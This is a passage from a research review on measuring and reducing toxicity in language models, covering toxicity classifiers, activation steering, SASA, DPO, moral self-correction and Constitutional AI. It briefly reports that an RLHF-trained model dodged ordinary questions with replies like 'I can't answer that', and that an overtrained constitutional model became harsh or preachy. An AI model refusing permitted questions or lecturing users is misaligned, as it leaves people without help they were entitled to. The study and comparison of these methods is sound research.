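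No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects the same idea of toxicity. It covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name, which would recreate the problem Pozzobon and colleagues found. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written definition of harmful text, so their results depend on who writes it. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* found Perspective better at detecting explicit toxicity and Llama Guard better at detecting subtly unsafe text. On the support forum for Discourse, software for online communities, users of its Perspective plugin are now advised to switch to general language models.

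How well such models agree with people depends on the task. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' answers.

That standard is easier to meet than it sounds. If 40% of a group finds a comment toxic, a single yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.06, but the average is still typically off by 24 percentage points. Reasoning before answering sometimes made the models less accurate, apparently because they began to apply a rule about toxicity instead of estimating how people would react. Amin and colleagues also expect models to do worse on small or rarely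 described groups.

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) looked beyond English, testing ten models on about 1,100 prompts in each of 28 languages. Native speakers adapted most of the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and wrote others about local taboos, such as the monarchy in Thailand. Human raters reached an average kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. None of the models, all from 2024 or earlier, came close. They recognised violence and insults well but often missed bias and microaggressions (small everyday slights). Llama Guard matched the human labels more often than any other language model but came almost last on kappa. Some labels were so common that a model could often match them without telling toxic text from harmless text.

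Later results are better, though they don't measure quite the same thing. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a specialised toxicity classifier beat all the language models only in Chinese, and correlated poorly with people's ratings in the other eight languages tested. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual annotators for South Asian languages, but they judged whether answers were safe, which covers more than toxicity. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found a kappa of 0.71 between a language model and people on a checklist of undesirable AI behaviour, and 0.76 between the people themselves.

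A language model used as a judge and the instructions it receives can also change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend open models with fixed versions, and ask researchers to publish the judge's settings and full instructions. They prefer human labels for new evaluations wherever possible.

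## Changing a model's internal activity to reduce toxicity

Self-debiasing and DExperts correct the word probabilities after the model computes them. Activation steering instead shifts the embeddings while the model is still computing the next word.

### The calculation, and what else it moves

The usual recipe, as Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GAPS*, has three steps:

1. Run the model on toxic and harmless texts and record the embeddings at one layer.
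2. Subtract the average toxic embedding from the average harmless one. The result is the steering direction v.
3. While the model writes, add a multiple of v to the embedding h at that layer, at every token:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Other researchers train a linear probe to recognise toxic text and subtract its weights instead.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the first for abusive wording and the second for strength of emotion. Toxic texts average (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, 1), so v is (−3, −2). With α at 1, a typical insult at (4, 3) moves to (1, 1), the harmless average. But a eulogy at (1, 4), which was never toxic, moves to (−2, 2) and loses half its emotion. Its first number is also now well below the usual value for harmless text, and the later layers may handle such an unusual embedding badly. The eulogy loses emotion because the toxic examples were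 more emotional as well as more abusive, so v reduces both.

Directions in real models overlap too. Cho, Kim and Ko (*DAPI*, 2025) trained separate probes for insults, obscenity, threats, attacks on identity and other toxicity in GPT-2 Large. The directions for insults and obscenity had a cosine similarity of 0.76, so pushing the model's internal activity one unit along either also moves it 0.76 units along the other. That overlap does little harm, because both are unwanted. The direction for attacks on identity is more worrying, because the words closest to it included "gays", "homosexuals" and "Jews", which name groups and are not slurs. Subtracting it should make the model less likely to mention these groups at all, which is the damage that audits of older methods found.

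Cho and colleagues tested their probes on the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which tend to produce extremely toxic text. Using a single general probe lowered the average Perspective score from 0.42 to 0.22. Their own method, which picks the best-matching of the five probes at each token, or none if no probe matches, lowered it to 0.09. This method also varies how strongly it changes the model's activity, so using separate probes may not explain the whole improvement.

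### A direction taken from a toxic prompt

Probes and averages need labelled texts. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, found the direction with a prompt instead, as self-debiasing does. For every token, the model first processes the text twice, once after a sentence announcing toxic text and once after a sentence announcing polite text. The researchers compare the two runs inside the attention parts of the network, which consist of many heads that each gather information from earlier words. The difference Δ between a head's two outputs shows what the toxic prompt changed there. The model then processes the plain text, and the researchers subtract that difference from each head's output z:

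z ← z − sΔ

The factor s is larger for heads that react strongly to the toxic prompt. Finally, the method rescales the outputs in each layer to their original overall size, so that the numbers passed to the rest of the network stay in their usual range.

The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large with 25 continuations per prompt. A larger GPT-2 measured the perplexity of the continuations.

| System | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity, toxic prompts |
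|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 38.2% | 84.2% | 11.9 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 20.3% | 65.5% | 23.3 |
| Toxification reversal | 17.5% | 62.5% | 13.8 |
| DExperts | 10.0% | 42.2% | 13.6 |

Reversal reduced toxicity slightly more than self-debiasing did, and it reduced fluency far less. DExperts did better still on toxicity, but Leong and colleagues suspect that its scores are inflated, because the toxicity classifier they trained for this test mistook toxic text for harmless text more often when it came from DExperts. Three graduate students also compared 50 pairs of continuations. They rated reversal less toxic than DExperts in 18.8% of judgements and more toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. The students agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.24), so this is weak evidence against a 20-point gap between the two methods.

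Across many prompts, the lower layers contributed little to the reduction in toxicity. In one example, the prompt was "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to". Without reversal, GPT-2 gave 14 violent or abusive verbs a combined probability of over 20%, and at about the 24th of its 36 layers their probability was close to 100%. With reversal, it was near zero from about the 16th layer on.

The method can only suppress the kinds of toxicity that the toxic prompt evokes. If a model has not learned to connect some form of abuse with the words in the prompt, the difference Δ will not contain it. Leong and colleagues therefore expect the method to work less well on small models.

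Reversal performed much worse in a later test by Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), reported in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*. On the challenging prompts, also with GPT-2 Large, it reduced expected maximum toxicity only from 0.88 to 0.77, and perplexity rose from 6.9 to 45.8. Self-debiasing at λ = 10 reached 0.38 in the same test, so the two studies rank the methods in opposite order. But the self-debiasing result looks too good. The paper reports that only 39% of prompts produced a toxic continuation in 25 attempts, while Schick and colleagues had found 46% toxic with one attempt per prompt, on similar prompts and a larger GPT-2. Changes in the Perspective API may explain some of this difference, but the set-ups probably differed as well.

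### SASA: reading toxicity from the embedding

Ko and colleagues developed a method of their own, SASA, which reads the model's embeddings but does not change them. They ran about two million online comments through the model, roughly 600,000 of them with some degree of toxicity according to human raters, and computed the average embedding of each group. The boundary between toxic and harmless text passes through the midpoint b of the two averages. Its direction w is the difference between the averages, corrected for how much the embeddings vary within each group. For each candidate token, SASA adds the token to the text, takes the new embedding g and computes its distance from the boundary:

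m = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

The distance is positive on the harmless side and negative on the toxic side. SASA converts the distances of all candidates into shares π that add up to 1, with larger shares for safer tokens, and changes each probability p as follows, before rescaling:

new p = p × e^(βπ)

With dozens of candidates, every share is small, so β must be large, up to 500 in the experiments. The researchers proved that this rule gives the best possible trade-off between a high average share and staying close to the model's original probabilities, with β setting the balance. In one example, a hateful text ends with "I wish you", and SASA lowers the probability that the next word is "die" from 0.03 to 0.003.

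The table compares SASA with RAD, which uses a similar formula but takes its scores from a separately trained model. It gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations, with perplexity in brackets. Both methods use β = 500.

| Model and prompts | Unchanged | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, challenging | 97.6% (6.9) | 34.8% (10.3) | 23.6% (15.4) |
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic | 19.0% (5.1) | 2.7% (6.4) | 2.1% (7.6) |
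| Llama 2 7B, challenging | 97.4% (5.3) | 49.9% (7.3) | 44.7% (7.2) |

SASA usually produced less toxic text than RAD, but it had higher perplexity in two of the three rows. The same run took 2.9 hours with unmodified Llama 2, 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 hours with RAD. On AttaQ, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, SASA lowered Llama 2's toxicity probability from 37.9% to 1.8%.

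The method worked best on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Its toxicity probability on the challenging prompts fell from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes toxicity easier to read from the embeddings, which fits the finding that instruction-trained models recognise toxic text far better than pretrained ones.

The term "self-detoxifier" is a slight overstatement, since people had to label two million comments. The labels came from Jigsaw, whose Perspective API also scored the results. SASA may therefore have learned some of Perspective's errors, which would make its text score as less toxic than it is.

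### How preference training reduces toxicity

Developers more often reduce toxicity by training the model. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. Let P be the probability that the model in training gives the preferred continuation, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and let N be the same ratio for the other continuation. The penalty is

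−log σ(β log P − β log N), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the penalty is 0.69. With β at 1, the penalty falls to 0.22 if the preferred continuation becomes twice as likely and the other becomes half as likely.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what this training changes inside a medium-sized GPT-2. They first looked for the source of toxic words in the feed-forward parts, where each key that matches the text adds its value to the embedding. They trained a linear probe for toxicity and picked the 128 values, out of about 98,000, whose directions were closest to the probe's. Many of these made swearwords and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the final embedding lowered the average toxicity score on the challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction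 lowered it to 0.245.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, which they had generated with GPT-2, using PPLM for the toxic ones. The score fell to 0.208. Yet the training had barely changed any part of the network, including the toxic values (all cosine similarities between old and new parameters were above 0.99). Instead, the text now activated the toxic values less strongly. Many tiny changes across the layers had added up to a small shift in the embeddings, enough to keep them away from the keys that trigger those values. The researchers could also undo the effect of the training by making the toxic values easier to activate again.

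*A Mechanistic Understanding* therefore describes DPO as bypassing the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. That description has held up, but *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-wrote, found that the toxic values explain little of the improvement. Setting only the 256 most toxic neurons (a neuron is a key with its value) to their activity levels after DPO reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

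The rest of the effect was spread over the whole network. After DPO, 52 to 58% of neurons pushed the embedding less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. Setting all the neurons in the first group to their post-DPO levels reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and almost as much in the other two. Some success was to be expected, because Yang and colleagues had selected these neurons for changing in the right direction, but the result shows that many small changes are enough to reduce toxicity.

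They concluded that the harmful abilities are only thinly masked, and tried to mask them in the same way without training. They weakened by 1% the neurons that push towards toxicity and strengthened by 1% those that push away from it, changing 55% of all neurons in total. The table compares this with ordinary steering and DPO on the challenging prompts. It shows average toxicity scores from Detoxify, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. The perplexities are calculated from the logarithms in the paper.

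| Model | Unchanged | Steering | DPO | 1% changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 (22) | 0.310 (24) | 0.210 (23) | 0.203 (22) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 (100) | 0.260 (250) | 0.245 (172) | 0.216 (96) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 (5.8) | 0.350 (9.3) | 0.191 (7.5) | 0.125 (5.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 (7.0) | 0.335 (15.2) | 0.241 (14.7) | 0.241 (7.1) |

Ordinary steering performed worst in every model, leaving more toxicity than DPO and raising perplexity more. In the Llama model, both methods more than doubled perplexity. The 1% changes hardly affected perplexity, but when Llama continued Wikipedia sentences, they reduced the overlap between its words and the real continuation from 0.225 to 0.196. DPO reduced it only to 0.221.

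These directions may not represent much of what "toxicity" covers. The tokens closest to the four probes were mostly swearwords. Yang and colleagues also replaced the probe with the difference between the embeddings of five swearwords and five friendly words, such as "hello" and "peace". At the same settings, this still lowered Llama's score from 0.496 to 0.318. Much of the measured improvement may therefore come from the model avoiding a few dozen words, which would do little against politely worded hatred.

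Representing toxicity may also take more than one direction. In GPT-2 Medium, the researchers split toxicity into three directions and found neurons that reduced it along one while increasing it along another. They suggest sparse autoencoders as an alternative. These networks are trained to rewrite an embedding as a sum of many separate directions, only a few of which are active at once, so swearing and threats, for example, might have different directions.

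### Steering only toxic text

The eulogy in the earlier example suffered because plain steering pushes every text equally. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, first released in December 2025, scale the push by how toxic the text appears. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier for each layer, which gives every token a score g between 0 and 1. In combination with plain steering, the formula becomes

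h ← h + gαv

If the classifier scores the insult 0.9 and the eulogy 0.1, the insult moves from (4, 3) to (1.3, 1.2), while the eulogy moves only from (1, 4) to (0.7, 3.8). Training the classifiers took only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, and finding the steering direction took another 32 harmless ones.

GAPS, from September 2026, also selects which numbers in the embedding to change. It leaves a number alone if it does not reliably differ between toxic and harmless text, or if its current value is more typical of harmless text. For the eulogy, GAPS would leave the first number alone because it is already at the harmless average. It would still lower the second, because an emotion score of 4 is more typical of the toxic examples. The overlap problem therefore remains wherever a harmless property is common in toxic text, though DSAS's classifier would keep the change small.

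Both studies reported the lowest toxicity each method achieved without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by more than 3%.

| Model and method | Toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unchanged | 29.4% | 10.7 | 74.2 |
| Plain steering | 14.2% | 11.1 | 73.1 |
| DSAS | 9.8% | 11.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, unchanged | 6.5% | 16.1 | 58.6 |
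| DSAS | 3.5% | 15.8 | 57.3 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.5% | 16.5 | 56.9 |

The two models were given different prompts, and the MMLU figures for Gemma are the average probability of the right answer, in percent, so only rows for the same model are comparable. GAPS helped less in a smaller model, Qwen 3 1.7B, where toxicity was 2.3% with GAPS and 4.1% with DSAS.

The gains from DSAS also varied between models. Combined with a more elaborate form of steering called LinEAS, DSAS cut toxicity from 9.8% to 4.0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 15.6% to 12.8% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

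Stable perplexity is weaker evidence of text quality for these methods than for older ones. Both studies measured it on Wikipedia sentences, which are rarely toxic, so a good result mainly shows that the method stays inactive on harmless text and is little evidence of quality when the method intervenes. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give examples of steering a model away from bananas instead of toxicity. Plain steering turned the opening of a fairy tale into talk of programming, while DSAS let the story continue. But after a sentence about a monkey that loves bananas, one version with DSAS produced nonsense about the monkey living in a computer file.

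### Steering selected attention heads

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) limits the intervention to a few attention heads. An existing method, ITI, chooses the heads from which a probe can best read toxicity. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, CausalDetox looks for heads that cause toxic output. For each head, it estimates the probability that text would be toxic with the head's signal and non-toxic without it. The researchers estimate these probabilities from recorded activity, without switching heads on and off, using a statistical model that tries to remove the influence of shared factors such as topic. They do not claim to have fully identified the causes.

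The choice of heads made a modest difference. In Llama 3 8B, with prompts based on ToxiGen, the average Detoxify score fell from 0.250 to 0.208 with ITI and to 0.183 with CausalDetox. Perplexity stayed at 13.0 with CausalDetox but rose to 19.4 with ITI. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, CausalDetox's largest advantage over ITI was 0.053 on the 0-to-1 scale. Two people also rated a sample of 60 texts from Llama and judged 24.0% of the unmodified model's texts toxic, compared with 20.3% for ITI and 18.4% for CausalDetox. With so few texts, the difference between the two methods is about one text.

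A very low toxicity score needs checking when steering is stronger. GPT-4o mini rated the output's fluency on a three-point scale, where 2 was the best score.

| Model | Heads | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

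In both models, toxicity almost disappeared only when the text became incoherent. Developers would also have to tune the strength for each model, because a strength of 5 on 18 heads ruined Mistral's text but left Vicuna 7B's fluency at 1.78.

Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, the largest model in any of these steering experiments. The results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use, and only someone with access to those models' internal numbers can test whether they do.

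## Asking and training models to correct themselves

Activation steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, but anyone who can send a model a message can ask it to behave better. Schick and colleagues had avoided direct requests because models like GPT-2 handled negation poorly. By 2023, models were much larger and developers had trained them to follow instructions, so Anthropic tested such requests. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found that adding one or two sentences to a prompt could make a large model's answers less biased without further training. They called this ability moral self-correction.

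### Three tests of a plain request

The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained them as chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. The researchers tested each model after 50 to 1,000 steps of this training.

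The first test, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "Can't be determined". A bias score of 1 means that every answer matches a negative stereotype, and 0 means that the answers don't lean either way. The researchers asked each question in three ways:

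- as it stood
- followed by "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes"
- with the same request, after which the model first wrote down how it might avoid bias

Without the request, the bias score was near 0 in small models and rose to about 0.20 in models with more than 22 billion parameters. In the largest model, the request alone lowered the score by about 43%, and the request combined with reasoning lowered it by about 84%.

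In the second test, Winogender, the model fills in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "The nurse notified the patient that ___ shift would be ending in an hour". The researchers measured the correlation between the probability of a female pronoun and the real share of women across 60 American occupations. Without a request to avoid stereotypes, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. Adding the request lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also used reasoning, the correlation was close to 0, mainly because the model wrote "their". When the request instead gave the real percentages of women and men, the correlation was close to 1. The model could follow two opposite ideas of fairness, and the researchers took no position on which was better.

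In the third test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a popular class. The researchers took test scores and grades from a survey of American law students and changed only the student's race. After 800 steps of RLHF, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the request and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student.

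That is an overcorrection, because the request was for a recommendation that in no way depended on race. The result also depended heavily on the amount of RLHF. With the request but no reasoning, the largest model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps, treated both groups equally after about 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. A model that checked its answers against the request should have kept treating the groups equally after that point. It looks more as if the request pushed the model in one direction and further RLHF strengthened that push.

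Ganguli and colleagues concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters, but the evidence for that threshold comes mostly from their pronoun test. The other two tests could hardly have shown self-correction in smaller models. On BBQ, the smaller models had almost no bias to correct, and in the admissions test, models below 52 billion parameters treated the two groups about equally.

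The ability to self-correct also depends on training. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) found it in Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with thorough safety training. On BBQ, Phi-3 did better than Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, both with and without a request to avoid bias. A model with 1 billion parameters got worse when given that request. The small models came from different developers, so 3.8 billion isn't a firm threshold either. When asked to give biased answers, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters became more biased on every test.

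None of these tests measured toxic text. They still support the idea that a model's knowledge of norms can restrain its output, because the researchers didn't define bias for the models or tell them how it would be measured.

### From a request to a training method

A request only helps if someone includes it. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a way to make the effect permanent. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, so it would assist with almost anything. They then proceeded as follows:

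1. They gave the model 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written about a quarter of these, and a language model had written the rest.
2. They asked the model to criticise its own answer according to a written principle and then to rewrite it. They did this four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.
3. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
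4. They had the fine-tuned model write two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model then judged which answer fitted a principle better. One principle asks what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.
5. They trained a preference model on these judgements and on 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to write answers that the preference model scored highly, as in RLHF.

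The list of principles is the "constitution". No person labelled any answer as harmful or harmless, but the method still needed many human judgements of helpfulness.

In one example, the model was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. It first recommended going at a busy time and taking small items. After one round of criticism, it advised against theft and mentioned food banks. The next critique called this answer perfect. The fourth critique objected that discussing illegality so frankly might be too intense for young children, although the question had nothing to do with children.

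Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. A model can evidently improve an answer without correctly identifying what is wrong with it. In large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a rewrite made no noticeable difference.

Crowdworkers talked to models of various sizes and stages of training and chose between pairs of answers, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The model fine-tuned only on the rewritten answers was more harmless than the helpful-only model, but less harmless than one trained with RLHF on human judgements of both qualities. It was less helpful than both. After the final stage, the constitutional model was the most harmless of all, with little loss of helpfulness. Having the judging model reason before it chose made the trained model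 slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over equally harmless answers that dodged the question. But the RLHF model had learned from older judgements that rewarded dodging, so it often gave replies such as "I can't answer that". With too much training, the constitutional model became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

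Anthropic has since revised the constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), it now mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing separate principles, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

### The case that self-correction is superficial

A model that improves its answers despite faulty critiques may not understand what it is correcting. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such understanding inside Mistral 7B. They asked the model to complete prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and then to make its answers less toxic, for ten rounds in all. The Perspective scores fell over several rounds.

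The researchers also trained a probe on online comments and measured how close the model's embeddings were to the probe's non-toxic direction. On their scale from 0 to 2, where lower means less toxic, the values in the later layers ranged only from about 0.98 to 1.03. They concluded that the requests hardly reduce toxicity inside the model and merely give it a shortcut to better-looking output.

They found further support in the answers to 300 prompts. In 87% of cases, the answers developed in a similar way: the model tended to keep a toxic phrase and add harmless text after it. In one answer, the model wrote that the goalkeeper Hope Solo had been suspended for calling Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". In later versions, it kept the phrase and added that many people had found the remark toxic and that she had apologised.

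This example is weak evidence of failure. A news report about an insult has a good reason to quote it, and adding that people condemned the remark is a sensible way to uphold the norm against insults. But keeping the insult and adding condemnation would be a fault if the model were insulting someone itself, and the added sentences could lower the toxicity score just by making the insult a smaller part of the text.

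The change inside the model is also larger than it looks. The scale appears to be 1 minus the cosine, so the cosine rose from −0.03 to 0.02. That change of 0.05 is about three times the typical cosine between two random directions, which is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, positive or negative, because Mistral 7B's embeddings have 4,096 numbers. The studies of DPO had already found that small internal shifts can prevent a lot of toxic text.

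In a companion study, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can tell which of two of their own answers, taken from the same series of corrections, is less toxic. Mistral 7B identified the less toxic answer less often than it had reduced toxicity through self-correction. On BBQ, self-correction also made the model worse at naming the stereotyped group for four of six kinds of bias. They concluded that models do not acquire moral self-correction in pretraining and rely on shallow associations between words.

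The toxicity comparison is less informative than it seems, because many pairs probably contained two almost equally harmless answers. The average toxicity score was only 0.053 without a request and 0.043 after the final round with one. The study also did not compare the same model before and after instruction training, which would have tested more directly what the model learned in pretraining.

In its results on feedback, comments from another language model cut the score to 0.022, but the score was 0.029 when Mistral also reasoned about its answer. Mistral tended to follow its own reasoning instead of the more useful comments.

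Later work also suggests that correction and diagnosis are partly separate skills. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025), Liu, Qi and colleagues traced self-correction to shortcuts in the text used for fine-tuning and found it difficult to improve both skills together. A good diagnosis can still help correction. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026), three instruction-trained models revised toxic replies best when the prompt included a diagnosis of what was wrong.

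### Requests that work like steering

*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines the direction in which a request shifts a model's embeddings. It tests six models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks: making text less toxic, making it toxic, making a character's action more moral, and making it immoral.

For the toxicity tasks, each model completed 500 prompts and revised its answers four times. The table gives average toxicity scores from two open classifiers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

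| Model | First answer | Asked once to be less toxic | Asked four times | First answer, non-toxic prompts | Asked once to be toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2 2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 0.025 | 0.877 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 0.035 | 0.840 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.017 | 0.778 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.729 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.711 |
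| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.601 |

The researchers subtracted the average embedding of the first answer from that of the revised one and compared this shift with a steering direction calculated from 4,000 toxic and 4,000 non-toxic prompts. The two were aligned, with requests for less toxic text moving the embeddings towards the non-toxic side and requests for toxic text moving them the other way. The shift from a request to be more concise was less aligned, and random directions showed almost no alignment. The result also held for steering directions calculated from a different collection of texts.

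This alignment is only weak evidence of how the request works. The researchers measured the shift on the answers, and an answer with fewer insults would probably be closer to the non-toxic side no matter what caused the improvement.

They therefore added the average shift directly to the embeddings of models that had received no request. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the written request did. They reported the best result over many layers and strengths, which favored the shift in this comparison. Still, the experiment shows that the shift alone is enough to make the text less toxic. Testing whether the request needs this shift would require blocking that direction and checking whether the request still had an effect.

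### Why repeated correction levels off

The first request accounts for 83 to 94% of each model's total reduction over four rounds in the table above. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied why such improvements level off. It found that another version of Zephyr 7B took about six rounds to level off on toxicity but only one on multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are limited.

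Their explanation is that a request activates a moral "concept" in the model, which then makes certain answers more likely. If c is the active concept, either moral or immoral, the probability of an answer y to an input x is

p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x) × p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x) × p(immoral | x)

Suppose the model writes harmless text 90% of the time when the moral concept is active and 30% of the time when the immoral one is. If a request raises the probability of the moral concept from 0.60 to 0.95, the chance of harmless text rises from 66% to 87%. Further requests can add at most 3 percentage points.

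The researchers found that the embeddings settled over the rounds and that the model's uncertainty, measured by how much its sampled answers varied in meaning, fell. A simple classifier used the change in the embeddings between two rounds to predict, with 83% accuracy, whether uncertainty would rise or fall. That figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because always predicting a fall might also do well. Toxicity levelled off before uncertainty reached its minimum, so falling uncertainty can't fully explain the change in toxicity.

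An immoral request easily disturbs the settled state. When the researchers inserted one in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the embeddings immediately became much more toxic, despite the earlier moral requests.

### Where the findings conflict

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they mostly measure different things. Liu and colleagues' probe measured how far a request moves the embeddings, while Lee and colleagues measured in which direction. Even a small shift can be in the right direction. The study of convergence examined how the effect changes over several rounds, and its researchers consider their results compatible with the claim that self-correction is superficial.

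The studies disagree about whether the internal shift matters, and Lee and colleagues have the better evidence because they changed the embeddings and observed the effect on the text. But self-correction is superficial in the sense that the model can still write toxic text, and a short request is enough to make it do so.

Pretrained models already contain a good deal of information about norms, but the results on RLHF and Phi-3 suggest that models need further training to act on a request to correct themselves.

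Models with faulty critiques still wrote better answers, so a model may be able to avoid toxic text without explicitly recognising it. The tests of diagnosis therefore challenge the earlier assumption by Schick and colleagues that a model must recognise toxic text to avoid it.

### How toxic chat models are now

Current chat models rarely write abuse when asked for it directly. In *TriEval* (2026), Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Claude Haiku refused every request for toxic text, including one for a message telling someone they are worthless.

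Continuing a toxic sentence is a harder test. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven older open models toxic and non-toxic prompts and scored the output with Perspective. The table shows toxicity probability for the two models they tested before and after instruction training.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
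| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 79.3% | 4.7% |

The paper describes these figures as average scores, but they can't be, because the pretrained Llama's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts was only 0.84, and an average score can't be higher than the average maximum. Instruction training clearly helped, most of all on harmless prompts, but both models still often continued toxic text with more toxic text.

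Developers now often train chat models further to reason before they answer, and this can undo some of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the final answers but not the reasoning. The table gives average Perspective scores in percent, so they are not comparable with toxicity probability.

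| Models | Neutral instruction | Told not to be toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Distilled (trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model) | 20.3 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Fine-tuned on written-out reasoning | 41.9 | 40.9 |

In the same results, telling recent models not to be toxic lowered toxicity scores by about a quarter in ordinary instruction-trained models and by about a third in two of the reasoning groups. It had almost no effect in models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. These figures are averages over a few models, and the models may not be comparable across groups. The pattern still fits the earlier finding that self-correction depends on a model's training as well as its size.

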